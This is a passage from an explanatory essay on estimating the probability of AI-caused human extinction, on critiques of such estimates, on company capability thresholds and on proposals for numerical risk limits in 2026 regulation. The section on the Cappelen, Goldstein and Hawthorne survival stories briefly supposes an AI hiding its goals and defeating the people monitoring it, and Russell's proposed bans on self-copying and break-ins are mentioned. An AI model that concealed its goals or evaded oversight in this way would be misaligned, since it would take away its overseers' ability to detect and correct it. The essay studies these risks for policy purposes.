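Russell's limit for extinction is generous to AI developers, however, because it is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. The three meltdowns at Fukushima destroyed a power station and forced towns to evacuate, while extinction would kill eight billion people. The physicist Adrian Kent scaled a nuclear-waste limit in proportion to the number of deaths and arrived at one in 10^15 a year.

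Russell's estimates of how far AI exceeds the limit also vary. In 2025 he said that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits a 10 per cent risk spread over a century. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he said "a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He seems to have reached the larger figure by dividing a total risk of 10 to 50 per cent by a yearly limit, which exaggerates the gap unless the whole risk falls within one year.

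### Whether such estimates are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past cases of a species building advanced AI to base an estimate on, as an insurer bases a driver's chance of a crash on the records of similar drivers. There is also no theory that predicts what AI will do in the way the laws of physics predict an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no way to test how good anyone's judgement is about such a rare event.

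A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimate of AI catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unlikely disasters a 1 in 100 chance, another gives each a 1 in a million chance, and none of them happens. The second forecaster's record looks slightly better. But if the first were right and the disasters were independent, there would be a 60 per cent chance of none happening, so the result gives little reason to trust the second over the first about AI.

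Some people who give estimates accept much of this. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom), and Axios observes that inside an AI company, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as frequencies.

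The answers also depend on who is asked and how. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the median among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023. People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to attend such an event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias in surveys of researchers, who may have entered the field because they were optimistic about it. In the 2023 survey, some researchers answered a narrower question about extinction caused by a failure to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the figure for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the broader risk must be at least as large.

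One reply is that the estimates could be far too high and still exceed the thresholds. The superforecasters were the most sceptical group, yet their estimate would have to be 50 times too high for the true yearly risk to be one in a million, and 5,000 times too high for it to meet Russell's limit. Errors that large are possible, though. A survey respondent who considers a danger negligible may still write "1 per cent" because it feels like a very small number.

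If nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, nobody can show that it is below one in a million. Aven and Seif's requirement of strong knowledge would then rule out treating the danger as de minimis. The requirement would not determine how much officials should spend on prevention, where Narayanan and Kapoor's warning still applies. A government that justified an expensive policy by the difference between a 3 per cent and a 10 per cent risk would be relying on a difference that nobody can verify.

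### The case for setting the risk aside

Some critics think the danger is too vague to assess. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a common formula in which risk depends on a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Everyone's life may be exposed, but "AI" covers so many technologies that it hardly identifies a hazard. He also wonders what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction.

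Extinction is also harder to bring about than many accounts suggest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so evidence that AI could bring down civilisation is not evidence that it could kill everyone. An engineered disease that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave about eight million people alive.

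Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that present AI systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Sarah Erfani, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", though she wanted people to work on the risks in the meantime.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. That would be a different catastrophe, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring AI. The Delphi experts rated deliberate misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks almost as likely to be catastrophic as anything else on their list.

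The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, answer the charge of speculation by looking at what a confident sceptic has to believe. They describe four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Governments ban the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
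- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

Each of these is speculative too. A worldwide ban would have to hold even though every country could gain by breaking it, and a monitoring system would have to keep working as the machines it monitors become steadily more capable.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Suppose a sceptic gives each a 90 per cent chance of working over the next century, even if the ones before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 over the century, which is one in a million a year. To reach Russell's limit, the sceptic would need about 97 per cent confidence in each. Cappelen and his colleagues think that ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable confidence. A sceptic who is almost certain that one safeguard will hold, for example because they believe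 current methods can never produce such powerful systems, does not need the other three. But if that confidence is misplaced, the other safeguards may fail together, since a system clever enough to hide its goals could also defeat the people monitoring it.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does not claim to know who is right, and says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he was unsure how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. It is uncertain whether they could, and someone who ignores small probabilities may take extinction seriously but still dismiss an individual mathematician's contribution.

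### Why companies use capability thresholds

The largest AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of performance that trigger specific precautions. For example, a company might promise tighter security and stronger filters once its model can help someone with ordinary scientific training make a known biological weapon. The companies do not promise to keep the chance of a catastrophe below a stated figure.

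Companies prefer these thresholds partly because they can test what a model can do. Engineers who estimate the risk of a reactor accident start by listing the ways equipment can fail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), this works poorly for general-purpose AI because people use it in countless settings and it can fail in ways that hide the error.

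But capability is only part of the risk. Suppose 50 groups a year would like to release a deadly germ, one in 100 of them makes a serious attempt, and help from an AI model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent. If the company's safeguards block that help nine times in ten, the model adds an average of one successful attack every 1,000 years. Without the safeguards, the same model adds one every 100 years. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a capability score as one input to a risk calculation.

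Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise unnoticed. If a company accepts a 20 per cent increase in risk with each new model, the risk will be about two and a half times as high after five models.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and her colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. *Safety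 Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that the frameworks do not adequately answer the old engineering question of how safe is safe enough.

### Proposals for numerical limits

Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model how their systems might cause harm and estimate the probability and severity of each scenario. Independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits society had set in advance. Other researchers suggest *quantitative risk tiers*, which attach precautions to ranges of estimated risk. In the germ example, a regulator might allow general release if the model added less than one attack in 10,000 years, require stronger safeguards if it added between one in 10,000 years and one in 100 years, and forbid release if it added more. With its safeguards, the model would fall in the middle tier.

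A published limit would be useful even if the estimates were rough. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of precautions, but outsiders cannot easily examine that level or notice when the company relaxes it. However, every factor in the germ calculation is open to dispute. A company that wanted to release its model could cut the estimated risk by a factor of ten by assuming five hostile groups instead of 50. Matthew Adler raises the same objection to exact thresholds for chemicals, and it is stronger for AI because regulators have even less data to challenge the company's assumptions.

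In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first make the value judgement of what probability of failure is acceptable for an AI system, and in which conditions the system must meet it. Engineers would then test the system on many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, without needing to see how it works inside. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system for cars.

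Braking suits this approach because engineers can describe road conditions and recognise a failure, but nobody can list the situations in which millions of people will use a general-purpose model. The method also covers only the system's own errors, not deliberate attacks, and it becomes impractical for very small probabilities. The inequality that Levy and Perl use to bound the error in an average score requires about 18,000 sampled inputs to get within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, and about 1.8 trillion to get within one in a million.

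Compliance with Russell's limit would be far harder to verify. Experience could confirm it only after about 300 million years without an extinction, and even a small chance that a developer's safety argument is flawed could exceed the limit. For now, such a rule would probably ban the most powerful systems. Russell may accept that. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told American senators that moving towards human-level AI with existing safety methods was an unacceptable risk, and that developers should have to prove their systems safe before release.

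He proposed banning some behaviour outright, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, but did not give senators a number. Aircraft regulators combine a numerical limit with an absolute rule, a ban on designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. A similar combination seems more workable for AI than a limit on extinction risk alone. Regulators could set numerical limits for narrower harms, such as attacks with known germs, where experts can at least argue about each step. They could forbid specific behaviour where they have no usable estimate.

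### What the rules and companies require in 2026

The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to estimate and model the "systemic" risks of their most advanced models. They must use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues report that the code does not define the term and that experts disagree about which methods qualify. Signatories set their own risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, and the code does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

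In September 2026, company leaders discussed proposals from an essay by Amodei, which called on the industry to "pace" AI development and admit more outside observers. The heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. Russell told NDTV that only slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that he wanted developers to have to meet conditions before releasing a system, as aircraft makers must before they carry passengers. In another interview with NDTV, he asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

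California requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A court would have much more to check if a company had promised to keep the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack below one in 10,000 than if it had promised to avoid "severe" risks, because the court could at least ask for the company's calculation.
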